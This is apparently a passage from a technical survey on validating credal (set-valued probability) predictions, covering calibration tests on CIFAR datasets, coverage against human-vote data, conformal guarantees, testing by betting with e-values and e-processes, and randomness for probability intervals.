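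In the synthetic experiments, Jürgens and colleagues used 400 inputs to learn the weights and another 400 for the test. With two models and two labels, the new test falsely rejected at close to the nominal level, though sometimes above it, while the older test rejected too rarely. Except with the kernel-based error, both tests detected every violation, even when the true probability was at most 0.05 outside the set. This is surprisingly good, because the frequency in 400 outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.025 when the true chance is near one half, so one would expect a test to miss many violations of that size. With ten models and ten labels, the new test missed fewer violations than the old one for each of the four calibration errors except the kernel-based one.

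Jürgens and colleagues also applied the test to CIFAR-10 and to CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. For each dataset, they tested two deep ensembles and four dropout networks, using two measures of calibration error. One is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the other on squared differences. On CIFAR-10, the same two of the six classifiers failed under both measures. On CIFAR-100, two failed under the Kullback–Leibler measure and all six failed under the squared-difference measure.

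The test result can depend heavily on the measure of calibration error. The clearest case is the plain average of one of the CIFAR-100 ensembles. Its p-value, the share of artificial datasets with at least as large an error as the real one, was 1.000 under the first measure and 0.000 under the second. In theory, both errors are zero only for a calibrated predictor, so the first measure most likely missed a miscalibration that the second detected. Jürgens and colleagues suspect that the first measure is more lenient because it resembles the loss used to train the models.

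Weights that depend on the input solve a real problem with the definition, but learning them did not change the test results in these experiments. Jürgens and colleagues ran the same test on the plain average of each ensemble's predictions, and the outcome was the same in all 24 cases. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point each time.

Both tests assume that the held-out examples are independent. If the photographs are frames from a few videos, 1,000 labels may contain only as much information as 100 independent ones. Chance errors are then about three times as large as the threshold allows for, and the test will reject calibrated sets too often. The next section covers tests by betting, which are better suited to data that arrive in sequence.

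The tests also assume that future inputs will resemble the held-out ones, and credal sets may not widen when the inputs differ. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, trained several credal classifiers on images of blood cells and then degraded the test images in five steps. Accuracy fell considerably, but the existing methods' sets grew only slightly, so passing the tests on clean images is little evidence of how a classifier will do on degraded ones. Their own method, which bases each set on the training examples most similar to the input, produced much wider sets as the images got worse.

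### Many labels for one input

Researchers can check the sets more directly on datasets that have many human labels for each item. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. ChaosNLI contains 100 judgements for each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, on whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers train a classifier on ordinary single labels, then check whether its credal sets contain the distribution of the annotators' votes.

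Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, evaluate credal sets by two numbers. Coverage is the share of inputs whose true distribution p(x) lies in the announced set S(x). Efficiency measures how narrow the sets are. With K labels, it is

1 − the average over all inputs of (1/K) Σₖ (upper probability of k − lower probability of k).

The three-way rain forecast from the first section has intervals of width 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, so its efficiency is about 0.82. The vacuous forecast has perfect coverage and an efficiency of 0. Efficiencies are hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of labels. If a classifier rules out eight of ten labels but lets the probabilities of the other two range anywhere from 0 to 1, its efficiency is still 0.80.

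Hofman and colleagues propose a method that needs only one trained network, which computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. The method adds a constant to one label's score, the same constant for all inputs, and recalculates the likelihood of the training labels. A constant counts as plausible if this likelihood stays above a chosen fraction of its original value. The smallest and largest plausible constants give the label's lower and upper probabilities. Lowering the fraction widens the sets, which can raise coverage but reduces efficiency.

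On CIFAR-10, this method dominated three of its competitors, meaning that it did at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. It also dominated an older likelihood-based ensemble method at high coverage and performed about as well at medium coverage. On ChaosNLI, it only matched the best competitors, but it could reach almost any level of coverage, while they could reach only high or low levels. Training took about 36 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with almost six hours for an ordinary ensemble of ten networks.

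Later comparisons on CIFAR-10H showed the same trade-off. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), using the benchmark of uncertainty methods in the software package *probly*, report that credal classifiers achieved higher coverage only with larger sets. The method of Löhr and colleagues maintained high coverage with good efficiency, but none of these results establishes validity.

Vote shares can differ from the true distribution, so a set that contains the true distribution may still miss the votes. Suppose that 90 percent of all potential annotators would call a picture a dog, the rest would call it a cat, and the classifier predicts an interval from 0.88 to 0.92 for "dog". The set is valid and very informative. But with 51 votes, the observed share falls within the interval only if exactly 45 or 46 people say "dog", which happens about 34 percent of the time. A prediction of exactly 0.9 would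 never cover the observed share, since 51 votes cannot split that way. Coverage measured against votes therefore favours wide sets. When the votes are unanimous, a set covers them only if it allows a probability of exactly 1 for one label and 0 for all the others. The intervals in the method above come close to these values but, rounding aside, never reach them.

The votes also describe how people label a picture, which may not be the distribution that matters. A blurred photograph may show an animal that is certainly a dog, even if a third of the annotators see a cat. In *probly*, Hofman and colleagues treat annotation as part of the process that generates the data and deliberately ignore the annotators' own uncertainty. That is reasonable for predicting labels, but less so when the labels stand for facts, as in medical diagnosis. The votes for different pictures are not independent either.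 The 2,571 people who labelled CIFAR-10H contributed about 200 labels each on average, so one person's habits affect many pictures.

Researchers can also construct the true distribution so that they know it exactly. Hofman and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple and popular kind of classifier, on several tables of real data and treated its predictions as the true distribution. They drew new labels from these predictions and trained the model under test on them. The model's sets were small and often contained the constructed distribution. This design avoids errors from counting votes, but a random forest's predictions may be easier to learn than the real distribution.

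Repeated labels are rarely available for a credal world model, because a history of observations and actions normally occurs only once unless it takes place in a simulator that someone can reset.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

A likelihood rule does not guarantee that its set of plausible distributions contains the true one with high probability when the sample is finite. Löhr and colleagues simulate a driving task in which crossing a hazardous cell causes a crash with probability 0.1. Their rule turns the recorded crossings into an interval for this probability. After 20 crossings without a crash, the upper end of the interval is 0.09, so the interval excludes the true value. Such a run is not rare, since it has probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their credal sets can have formal guarantees like those of conformal prediction, a general method for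 producing sets that contain an unknown quantity with a chosen probability.

The method could be applied to credal sets as follows. Suppose the true distribution is known for 99 calibration inputs. The radius is the 90th smallest distance between the model's prediction and the true distribution across these inputs. The credal set for a new input consists of all distributions within this radius of the model's prediction. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that their order carries no information, its distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set therefore contains the true distribution with a probability of at least 90 percent. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the radius will be large.

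The true distributions are normally unknown, so Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, replaces them with a larger model's predictions. A small model's credal sets then contain the larger model's distribution with high probability. If the larger model is wrong, this guarantee still holds, but the sets may well exclude the true distribution.

Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, need only one outcome per input because their guarantee is weaker. Their intervals have a chosen probability of containing the value of some calibrated prediction. When the outcome is rain or no rain, this value is a probability of rain, but not necessarily the true probability for that day. If the true probability alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, an interval around 0.5 can meet the requirement every day. They use an interval because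 nobody can construct an exactly calibrated prediction for new data from a finite sample.

Even with true distributions to calibrate on, the 90 percent is an average over inputs, and many inputs can fall below it. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues tested four conformal methods that produce sets of labels, not sets of distributions, and are meant to include the correct label 90 percent of the time. On synthetic data, all four came within about a percentage point of that target. But when Hofman and colleagues used the known distributions to check each input separately, only 61 to 64 percent of the inputs had a label set with a total probability of at least 0.9.

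The same can happen with credal sets, and it matters more when an agent's own actions determine which inputs it receives. Suppose a robot's model is valid for moves to the right but not for moves to the left, and 5 percent of the calibration data are moves to the left. The model's coverage is 95 percent on the calibration data as a whole and zero on a route that only goes left.

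## Testing a set of probabilities by betting against it

The tests on held-out data need a fixed number of independent examples, chosen in advance. A robot's observations arrive one at a time and depend on what happened before, and the people overseeing it want to look at the evidence as it comes in. Testing by betting suits this situation. A bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the forecasts, on terms that offer no expected profit if the forecasts are valid. A large profit is therefore evidence against the forecasts.

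### The game and its fair bets

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk introduced the game between Forecaster, Sceptic and Reality and developed a theory of probability based on it. In the original version, Forecaster announces a single probability, and Sceptic may buy or sell tickets at that price. De Cooman and De Bock extended the game to intervals, with Sceptic buying at the upper end and selling at the lower end. Forecaster and Sceptic both see all earlier outcomes before they move, and the rounds need not be independent.

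Sceptic is the bettor. The first section described the trades open to Sceptic as the gambles whose upper expectation is at most 0. It is more convenient to count everything the bettor gets back, including the stake, and the rule is then that the upper expectation of the payoff is at most the stake. For a stake of 1 and a credal set U, a fair bet is a function e that gives every outcome x a payoff e(x) ≥ 0 such that

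Σₓ p(x) e(x) ≤ 1 for every p in U.

Payoffs cannot be negative because the bettor may not borrow. Statisticians call a payoff of this kind an e-value. ("Fair" only means fair to Forecaster. A bet that always pays back half the stake also qualifies.)

The model of the robot on the windy line gives each move a success probability between 0.65 and 0.85. Kurečka and colleagues consider a bet that pays 1.1 on a success and 0.4 on a failure. Its expected payoff is highest when the success probability is 0.85, where it equals 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. This is less than the stake of 1, so the bet is fair. The bet amounts to keeping 0.40 in cash and buying 0.7 of a ticket at 0.85, which costs 0.595. The remaining 0.005 of the stake is wasted.

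Dividing any non-negative payoff by its upper expectation gives a fair bet, as long as the upper expectation is positive. The umbrella seller's takings of 0, 10 and 40 had an upper expectation of 11, so dividing them by 11 gives a fair bet against that forecast, with payoffs of 0, 0.91 and 3.64.

A tester can sometimes bet against a set of probabilities without listing its members. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test the claim that the expected change in a danger score from one step to the next is zero or less. If δ is the actual change, the payoff 1 + λδ is a fair bet for any λ ≥ 0 small enough to keep the payoff from going negative.

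A bettor cannot win anything against the vacuous forecast, which is the set of all distributions. For any outcome, the set includes a distribution that makes it certain, so no fair bet can pay more than 1. More generally, De Cooman, Persiau and De Bock (2023) prove in *Randomness and Imprecision* that every strategy available to the bettor against a wide forecast is also available against a narrower one inside it.

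### Wealth and Ville's inequality

In each round the bettor stakes everything, which is no real restriction because part of the payoff can be cash. The wealth after t rounds is the product of the payoffs so far,

W_t = e₁(x₁) · e₂(x₂) · … · e_t(x_t),

where each bet may depend on all earlier outcomes. If the model is valid, the next payoff has an expected value of at most 1 after every history, so

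E[W_{t+1} | history] = W_t · E[e_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) | history] ≤ W_t.

A test supermartingale is a process that starts at 1, is never negative, and satisfies this inequality under every distribution the model allows. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives E[W_n] ≤ 1 for every n.

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a process is unlikely ever to become large. If the model is valid, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To prove it, suppose that the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α and keeps the money. Stopping amounts to placing a bet that pays 1 whatever happens, so the result is still a test supermartingale, and its expected value after n rounds is at most 1. In every run where the wealth reached 1/α by round n, the bettor still holds at least that much. Therefore

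1 ≥ E[wealth after n rounds] ≥ (1/α) · P(wealth reaches 1/α by round n),

and the probability on the right is at most α. Since n doesn't appear in this bound, it also holds for the probability of ever reaching 1/α.

For a false-alarm probability of 5 percent, the threshold is a wealth of 20. One can check the wealth after every round for years, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5 percent. By contrast, someone who repeats an ordinary 5 percent significance test after each observation, and stops at the first rejection, is practically certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) counts this among the defects of the p-value as a measure of evidence. Wealth also carries over from one study to the next. If one team stops at a wealth of 5, a second team can decide to collect more data because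 of that result, and if it quadruples the money, the total is 20.

The multiplication is essential. Suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, with a separate bet on each toss that pays 2 on heads and 0 on tails. Each bet is fair, but a person who waits for the first heads and reports only that toss will always report a payoff of 2. Chugg and colleagues warn that e-values that are valid at each fixed time need not be valid at a time chosen by looking at the data.

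De Cooman and colleagues state Ville's inequality without assuming a true distribution. They define the upper probability of an event as, roughly, the smallest starting capital that lets a bettor guarantee having at least 1 whenever the event happens. A bettor can play any strategy with a starting capital of α instead of 1, scaling every bet by α and stopping when the wealth reaches 1. This happens in exactly the cases where the original wealth reaches 1/α, so the upper probability of those cases is at most α.

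### How fast the wealth grows

Ville's inequality limits false alarms. It doesn't promise an alarm when the model is wrong, and how soon one comes depends on the bets.

On the windy line, moves to the right really succeed with probability 0.95. Because payoffs multiply, their logarithms add up, and in the long run the logarithm of the wealth grows at an average rate of E_q[ln e] per round, where q is the true distribution. For the bet that pays 1.1 or 0.4, this growth rate is

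0.95 · ln 1.1 + 0.05 · ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045.

The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 rounds.

To find the best possible bet, one needs a measure of how far q is from the set. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)),

which is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For any fair bet e and any member p of the set,

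E_q[ln e] = D(q‖p) + Σₓ q(x) ln(e(x)p(x)/q(x)) ≤ D(q‖p) + ln Σₓ p(x)e(x) ≤ D(q‖p).

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, and the second because e is fair. So no fair bet can grow faster than D(q‖p) for any p in the set. The tightest limit comes from the member p* with the smallest D(q‖p), which is called the reverse information projection of q onto the set.

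The bet e*(x) = q(x)/p*(x) reaches the limit, since its growth rate is D(q‖p*) by definition. It is also fair, because the set is convex. The straight line from p* to any other member p stays inside the set, so D cannot fall below its minimum, D(q‖p*), along that line. At p*, D changes along the line at the rate 1 − Σₓ p(x)q(x)/p*(x). This rate cannot be negative, so the expected payoff of e* under p is at most 1.

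In the example, the member closest to 0.95 is 0.85. The best bet is to spend two thirds of the wealth on tickets and keep one third. This multiplies the wealth by 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.118 on a success and by 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.333 on a failure. The logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.051 a round on average, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 59 rounds.

The bettor doesn't know the true rate and has to use a guess instead. The table shows the results of different guesses when the true rate is 0.95.

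| Guess | Share of wealth spent on tickets | Payoff on success | Payoff on failure | Mean payoff | Growth per round | Rounds to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1/3 | 1.059 | 0.667 | 1.039 | 0.034 | 88 |
| 0.95 | 2/3 | 1.118 | 0.333 | 1.078 | 0.051 | 59 |
| 0.985 | 9/10 | 1.159 | 0.100 | 1.106 | 0.025 | 120 |
| 1 | all | 1.176 | 0 | 1.118 | −∞ | 19, if none fails |

The mean payoff is a poor guide because it is highest in the last row, where the bettor loses everything at the first failure and reaches 20 only if the first 19 moves all succeed, which has a probability of 0.38. All four bets are fair, so a bad guess slows the test but never raises the false-alarm probability above α. The guess can come from the success rate so far, a neural network or a hunch, as long as the bettor makes it before seeing the outcome.

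The numbers of rounds are only typical values. With the best bet, the wealth reaches 20 after 27 rounds if every move succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time. Each failure cuts the wealth to a third, and about ten successes are needed to recover the loss.

The speed depends on more than the distance between the true probability and the interval. Moves to the left succeed with probability 0.55, which is also 0.10 outside the interval, but the best bet against the model on these moves grows by only 0.021 a round and needs about 141 rounds. Outcomes vary much more when the success rate is near one half, so the same discrepancy takes longer to detect.

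The method works the same way for more than two outcomes. The three-way forecast from the first section gave a dry day 0.50 to 0.70, light rain 0.20 to 0.40 and heavy rain 0.05 to 0.20. Suppose the true probabilities, q, are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. For sets made from intervals, Kurečka and colleagues find p* with a known rule. They multiply all the probabilities in q by a common factor and replace any that are out of bounds with the nearest bound, choosing the factor so that the total is 1. Here the factor is 1 and p* is 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The best bet multiplies the wealth by 0.8 on a dry day, by 1 in light rain and by 1.5 in heavy rain, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 93 days.

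They also prove that if the credal set has finitely many corners, every fair bet has a counterpart of the form q/p* that pays at least as much on every outcome, so a bettor needs to consider only bets of this form. For example, the bet that paid 1.1 or 0.4 is slightly worse than the one based on a guess of 0.94, which pays 1.106 or 0.4. If the bettor thinks the forecast is right, meaning that the guess q lies in the set, then p* equals q and the bet always pays 1, which is the same as not betting.

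### The alternating days again

If the true chance of rain is 0.2 on odd days and 0.8 on even days, a forecaster who gives a chance of 0.4 to 0.6 every day still passes most of the calibration criteria. A bettor who places the same bet every day cannot refute this forecast either. It rains on half of the days, so the bettor's long-run growth rate is the average log-payoff at a rain probability of 0.5. That rate cannot be positive, because the bet is fair and 0.5 is in the forecast interval. More generally, a bettor who treats all the cases in a group alike can profit in the long run only if the group's frequencies lie outside the set, so this kind of betting tests calibration within groups.

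Betting separately on odd and even days changes the result. On odd days the member closest to 0.2 is 0.4, so the best bet pays 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 if it rains and 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 if it stays dry. On even days the payoffs are swapped. The natural log of the wealth grows by about 0.092 a day on average, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 33 days. In that time, the number of rainy days would usually still be within the bounds of Höltgen's counting criterion.

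This assumes that the bettor knows which days are the dry ones. A bettor who suspects a pattern but doesn't know its direction can put half of the stake on each of the two strategies. The combined wealth is still a test supermartingale, because the average of two fair strategies is fair. In the worst case the wrong strategy loses its half, so the right one has to grow by a factor of 40 instead of 20, which takes about 40 days instead of 33. If the bettor splits the stake equally among ten strategies and only one is right, it takes about 58 days. The added time grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies, but a pattern that none of them covers may never be detected.

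The bettor doesn't have to believe in the pattern they bet on. Chugg and colleagues describe how Ryabko and Monarev ran the output of standard random number generators through file-compression programs such as zip. If the bits were independent fair coin tosses, shortening a file by k bits would correspond to a wealth of 2ᵏ, so saving only ten bits gives a wealth of more than 1,000. Ryabko and Monarev found that many files could shrink substantially. This is strong evidence against fair coin tosses, but it doesn't show that the generators work like zip. Likewise, an alarm is evidence against the model but not for the bettor's guess. Low wealth is not evidence for the model either, since a bettor who never risks anything always has a wealth of 1.

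### Why bets cannot separate a set from its convex hull

The set of coins from the first section, whose chance of heads is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4, does not include a fair coin, but no one-round bet can exploit that. A bet that is fair for both the 1/4 coin and the 3/4 coin has an expected payoff of at most 1 under each. Its expected payoff for a fair coin is the average of these two, so it is also at most 1.

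The same goes for every set, since adding mixtures never changes the largest expected payoff. A bet that is fair for a set is therefore also fair for all mixtures of its members and the limits of those mixtures, which form the set's closed convex hull, the smallest credal set that contains it. Betting can distinguish any distribution q outside the hull from the set, because q's distance D(q‖p*) from the hull is positive and the bettor's money grows at that rate under the best bet. One-round bets therefore cannot distinguish a set from its closed convex hull.

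Every statistical test shares this weakness. Suppose that somebody tosses a hidden fair coin before each round to decide whether to use the 1/4 coin or the 3/4 coin. Every visible toss then comes from a coin in the set, but the record has exactly the same distribution as tosses of a fair coin, so no test can distinguish the two cases.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limit has consequences for regulators. In the paper, a regulator sees only the results of a provider's AI model, such as its errors on test cases. Providers pay a fee C to enter the market and choose a licence, which determines from the results how much they may earn, up to some cap. The regulator wants a provider that breaks the rules to expect to earn no more than C under any licence, and one that complies to expect to earn more than C under at least one. When earnings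 are divided by C, the first condition makes every licence a fair bet against the set of non-compliant distributions, with the provider betting that its own model is compliant.

The main theorem of Singh and colleagues is that suitable licences exist if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex, which makes it a credal set. An example shows why convexity matters. Suppose the rule requires accuracy above 85 percent in each of two equally large groups of users. A provider has one model that is right 80 percent of the time in the first group and always in the second, and another with the opposite pattern. Both break the rule. But if the provider sends each request to one of the models at random, accuracy is 90 percent in both groups, which complies with the rule. The regulator should therefore offer the mixture a licence with expected earnings above C. The mixture's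 expected earnings are the average of the two models' expected earnings under the same licence, so at least one of the non-compliant models would also have expected earnings above C.

Singh and colleagues regard the mixture as a way around the rule, because the provider has not improved either model. One could reply that users in both groups really do get 90 percent accuracy. The regulator's problem is the same on either view, since no set of licences can admit the mixture and keep out both of its ingredients. A cautious regulator can prohibit the whole convex hull, but this also excludes an honest provider whose single model is right 90 percent of the time in both groups. The alternative is a different rule. A minimum for a weighted average of the two accuracies works, because a mixture of models that miss it must miss it as well. Checklists are a common source of trouble, since a provider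 who fails any one item is non-compliant and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. (All of this assumes that providers know how their models perform and care only about expected earnings.)

In a simulation, two regulators prohibited the same three distributions over three outcomes: (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) and its two rearrangements. The provider mixed the three equally, which makes every outcome equally likely. One regulator compared the likelihood of the results under the mixture with their highest likelihood under any of the three prohibited distributions, and granted the provider a profitable licence. The other tested against the whole convex hull of the three distributions, which left the provider with no reason to enter.

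The first regulator's ratio, calculated over a whole record, is a good test of a different hypothesis, which is that the provider uses the same one of the three models for every request.

### Hypotheses about whole sequences

If someone tosses the same coin in every round, and its chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4, a long record with half heads rules out both possibilities, which no single round could do. But a bettor who must place a fair bet in every round cannot profit from this, because each bet must be fair for both coins and is therefore fair for their mixture.

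The problem is worst for the hypothesis that the chance of rain is the same every day, with any value between 0 and 1. The expected wealth tomorrow under a test supermartingale for this hypothesis must not exceed the wealth today, whatever the constant chance is. If the chance is nearly 1, the wealth cannot increase when it rains, and if it is nearly 0, the wealth cannot increase when it stays dry. So the wealth never increases, and no test supermartingale can give evidence against the hypothesis, even if dry and wet days strictly alternate for a century.

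*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) explains this by a kind of convexity that applies to whole sequences. If a process is a supermartingale under two distributions, it is also one under any distribution that follows the first up to some round and then switches to the second, even if the decision to switch depends on what has happened so far. A set closed under such switching is called fork-convex, a property closely related to being rectangular. Repeatedly switching among constant chances of rain can approximate every possible process of wet and dry days. A supermartingale that is valid for all constant chances is therefore valid for all of these processes and cannot refute any of them.

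The solution is to play many games at once. For each constant chance p, a separate bettor plays against p alone, and the test reports the wealth of the poorest bettor. If the true chance is p, this minimum never exceeds the wealth of the bettor against p. Ville's inequality applies to that bettor, so the probability that the minimum ever reaches 1/α is still at most α. The minimum is an example of an e-process, a non-negative process whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the hypothesis, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but not every e-process is a test supermartingale. Koning (2026), in *The E-measure*, similarly takes as an axiom that the evidence against a hypothesis is the least evidence against any of the more specific hypotheses that imply it.

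Ramdas and colleagues work this out for strict alternation. Every bettor predicts dry, wet, dry, wet and so on with certainty. If the prediction has been right so far, the bettor who plays against p has a wealth of 1 divided by the probability that p gives to the record. After four days, the poorest bettor is the one who plays against a rain probability of 0.5, with a wealth of 2⁴ = 16. After five days, three of them dry, the poorest bettor plays against 0.4 and has a wealth of about 29, which is enough for an alarm at the 5 percent level.

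The fifth day shows why the minimum is not a supermartingale. Suppose that every day is dry with probability 0.9. After the first four days the minimum is 16, and it is expected to rise to about 0.9 × 29 ≈ 26 on the fifth. The test is still valid because such a dry climate would hardly ever produce those first four days (probability 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0081). An e-process only has to be fair as seen from the start, while a supermartingale has to be fair after every history, however unlikely.

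The difference also shows in the example where the rain chance is 0.2 on some days and 0.8 on others. The best bettor needed about 33 days against the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 when the chance could change every day. An e-process against a single unchanging chance needs only about 16 days, even if that chance can be anything from 0 to 1. The changing chance fits better because it can be 0.4 on the days when the true chance is 0.2 and 0.6 on the days when it is 0.8, while the best fixed chance is 0.5 every day.

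The one-wind model of the first section is a similar case. In that model, a single unknown w links the success rates to the right and to the left. Success rates of 0.85 in both directions contradict the model, but no test supermartingale can detect this, because each direction taken alone could have a success rate of 0.85. With one bettor for each value of w, and equally many moves in both directions, even the poorest bettor has a capital of at least 20 after about 100 moves.

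E-processes also have limits. Suppose somebody chooses once, at random, between a coin with a 0.3 chance of heads and one with a 0.7 chance, and tosses it forever. For an observer who doesn't know which coin was chosen, the chance of heads on the next toss depends on the earlier tosses. But every record comes from a single coin, so no test can reject the hypothesis of a constant chance with a probability above its false-alarm rate. Even where an e-process could work, it has to be designed to detect the right pattern. Ramdas and colleagues construct one that averages over all the ways tomorrow's chance might depend on today's outcome. Its wealth grows exponentially when there is such a dependence. However, it loses nearly all its wealth against a sequence that repeats two dry days and two wet days, because a dry day is followed by a dry one as often as by a wet one.

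Whether a test needs an e-process depends on the hypothesis. Ramdas and colleagues prove, under a mild technical condition, that if the set of distributions over whole sequences is fork-convex, then for every e-process there is a test supermartingale that is never lower. If the set isn't fork-convex, a test supermartingale cannot detect any process that switching among members of the set can produce. Credal world models avoid this problem because they are rectangular by definition, so switching among their members produces only distributions already in the set. Kurečka and colleagues prove that betting round by round is enough for these models if each set has finitely many corners.

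## What data can and cannot tell about imprecision

A bettor who gets rich against a credal set has strong evidence that the true distribution lies outside it, but no bet can give evidence that the set is wider than necessary. Suppose the robot on the windy line succeeded on 75 percent of its moves in both directions. The model that gives each move a 0.65 to 0.85 chance of success would then be valid, and so would the precise forecast of 0.75. Every bet available against the interval is also available against the precise forecast, so data that don't discredit the precise forecast can't discredit the interval either.

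Data also cannot favour a set over all the precise forecasts inside it. For any record of the robot's moves, a forecast of 0.85 before every success and 0.65 before every failure stays inside the interval, and no other forecast inside the interval gives the record a higher probability. Because such a forecast always exists, even though nobody could have announced it in advance, the idea that the world is itself imprecise, with no exact chance behind each move, never fits the data better than the idea that the exact chances change from move to move.

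Whether a set of probabilities has to be as wide as it is depends on which narrower models it is compared with. For example, data can rule out every constant probability, so that a constant forecast has to be an interval, but some precise forecast that changes over time will always remain consistent with the data.

### The price of width

A model that predicts with wider intervals takes longer to refute. On the windy line, where moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95, the best bet against the interval from 0.65 to 0.85 typically took 59 moves to reach a wealth of 20. The table gives the same calculation for other forecasts centred on 0.75.

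| Forecast | Growth per move | Moves to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.75 | 0.144 | 21 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 0.094 | 32 |
| 0.65–0.85 | 0.051 | 59 |
| 0.60–0.90 | 0.017 | 179 |
| 0.57–0.93 | 0.0034 | 884 |
| 0.55–0.95 | 0 | no typical number |

The last interval contains the true rate, so no fair bet grows on average, and the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent. When an interval narrowly excludes the true rate, the wait is very long, because the growth rate shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between the true rate and the nearest bound. The added wait also depends on where the true rate lies. For moves to the left, which succeed with probability 0.55, replacing the precise forecast with the interval from 0.65 to 0.85 raises the wait from 32 moves to 141.

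A wide model survives errors that hardly matter. If the true rate were 0.80, the best bettor would typically refute a precise forecast of 0.75 after about 430 moves, even though few users of the model would care about the difference. An interval forecast that contains 0.80 would rightly survive. The betting test does not reward forecasters for giving narrow intervals; scoring rules are used for that.

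### A fixed bias and a changing one

An interval from 0.4 to 0.6 for a coin's chance of heads may mean that the chance is one fixed value in that range or that it can change from toss to toss within the range.

Now suppose the chance of heads is 0.4 on odd tosses and 0.6 on even ones. In 1,000 tosses, the expected counts are 200 heads on the odd tosses and 300 on the even ones. With a fixed bias, the two counts would differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of at most 16. A difference of 100 therefore rules out every fixed bias, but it is consistent with a bias that changes within the interval, since the interval contains both 0.4 and 0.6.

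The e-process from the previous section, with one bettor against each fixed bias from 0.4 to 0.6, gives the same result if all the bettors bet on the odd–even pattern. If the record matches the expected counts, the bettor against 0.5 has the least wealth. Even so, the logarithm of this bettor's wealth grows by about 0.020 a toss, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 tosses and exceeds 500 million after 1,000.

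The distinction matters when estimating an interval from data. A statistician who assumes a fixed bias and sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses will calculate a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.53. This interval excludes both of the coin's actual chances of heads, and more data would only narrow it.

Data can also refute the intermediate claim that the bias changes without regard to earlier results. Under that claim, two successive tosses differ with probability at most 0.52, as calculated earlier. If the chance of heads is 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails, they differ with probability 0.6. About 300 of 500 separate pairs will then differ, which is more than three standard deviations above 260, the highest expected number under the claim. A bettor can exploit this only by treating each pair of tosses as a single round, because the bettor cannot detect such switching with bets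 that are fair toss by toss.

### Sequences that are random for an interval

The question of how wide an interval must be has clearer answers for infinite sequences, where luck no longer obscures the result. As described earlier, De Cooman and De Bock call a sequence random for an interval if no allowed betting strategy earns unbounded winnings against it. A strategy is allowed only if it is implementable, which roughly means that a computer program can carry it out. Without this restriction, no sequence would be random for a fair coin, because for any sequence of heads and tails, some strategy bets correctly on every toss. But all programs can be put in a numbered list, and if the outcomes come from chances within the interval, then with probability 1 no strategy on the list earns unbounded winnings.

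The definition comes in several strengths, depending on what "implementable" and "rich" mean. Computable randomness considers strategies whose wealth a program can calculate to any desired precision. Martin-Löf randomness is stricter, because it also considers strategies whose wealth a program can only approach from below, without knowing how close it has come. Schnorr randomness is more lenient than either. It ignores a bettor whose wealth grows without limit but too slowly to keep up with any growing target that a program could set. Church randomness involves no bets, only the selection rules described earlier. (For Martin-Löf and Schnorr randomness, De Cooman and colleagues prove that definitions based on statistical tests give the same sequences as those based on bets, under conditions that include computable forecasts.)

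A sequence that is random for one interval is random for every wider one. Under computable randomness, a sequence that is random for two intervals is also random for their overlap. For example, the intervals from 0.3 to 0.6 and from 0.5 to 0.8 overlap from 0.5 to 0.6. The proof takes any betting strategy against the overlap and divides its bets between two bettors. One makes the bets on heads, which are fair against the first interval because their price depends on its upper bound, 0.6. The other makes the bets on tails, which are fair against the second interval because their price depends on its lower bound, 0.5. The original strategy's wealth is the product of the two bettors' wealth, so if it is unbounded, at least one of theirs is unbounded.

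This suggests that every sequence has a smallest interval for which it is random, and *The Smallest Probability Interval a Sequence Is Random for* (Persiau, De Bock and De Cooman, 2021) proves it for Church randomness. Under computable and Schnorr randomness, a sequence may not be random for the smallest interval itself. For example, an earlier section described a sequence whose chance of rain alternates above and below one half by an amount that slowly fades. That sequence is random for every interval that extends to both sides of one half, but not for one half itself. The paper therefore calls a sequence "almost random" for an interval if it is random for every interval that extends slightly beyond it at both ends. Every sequence has a smallest interval for which it is almost random, whether or not a program can compute that interval's bounds. For Martin-Löf randomness the question is open,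 except for sequences that are random for some computable precise forecast.

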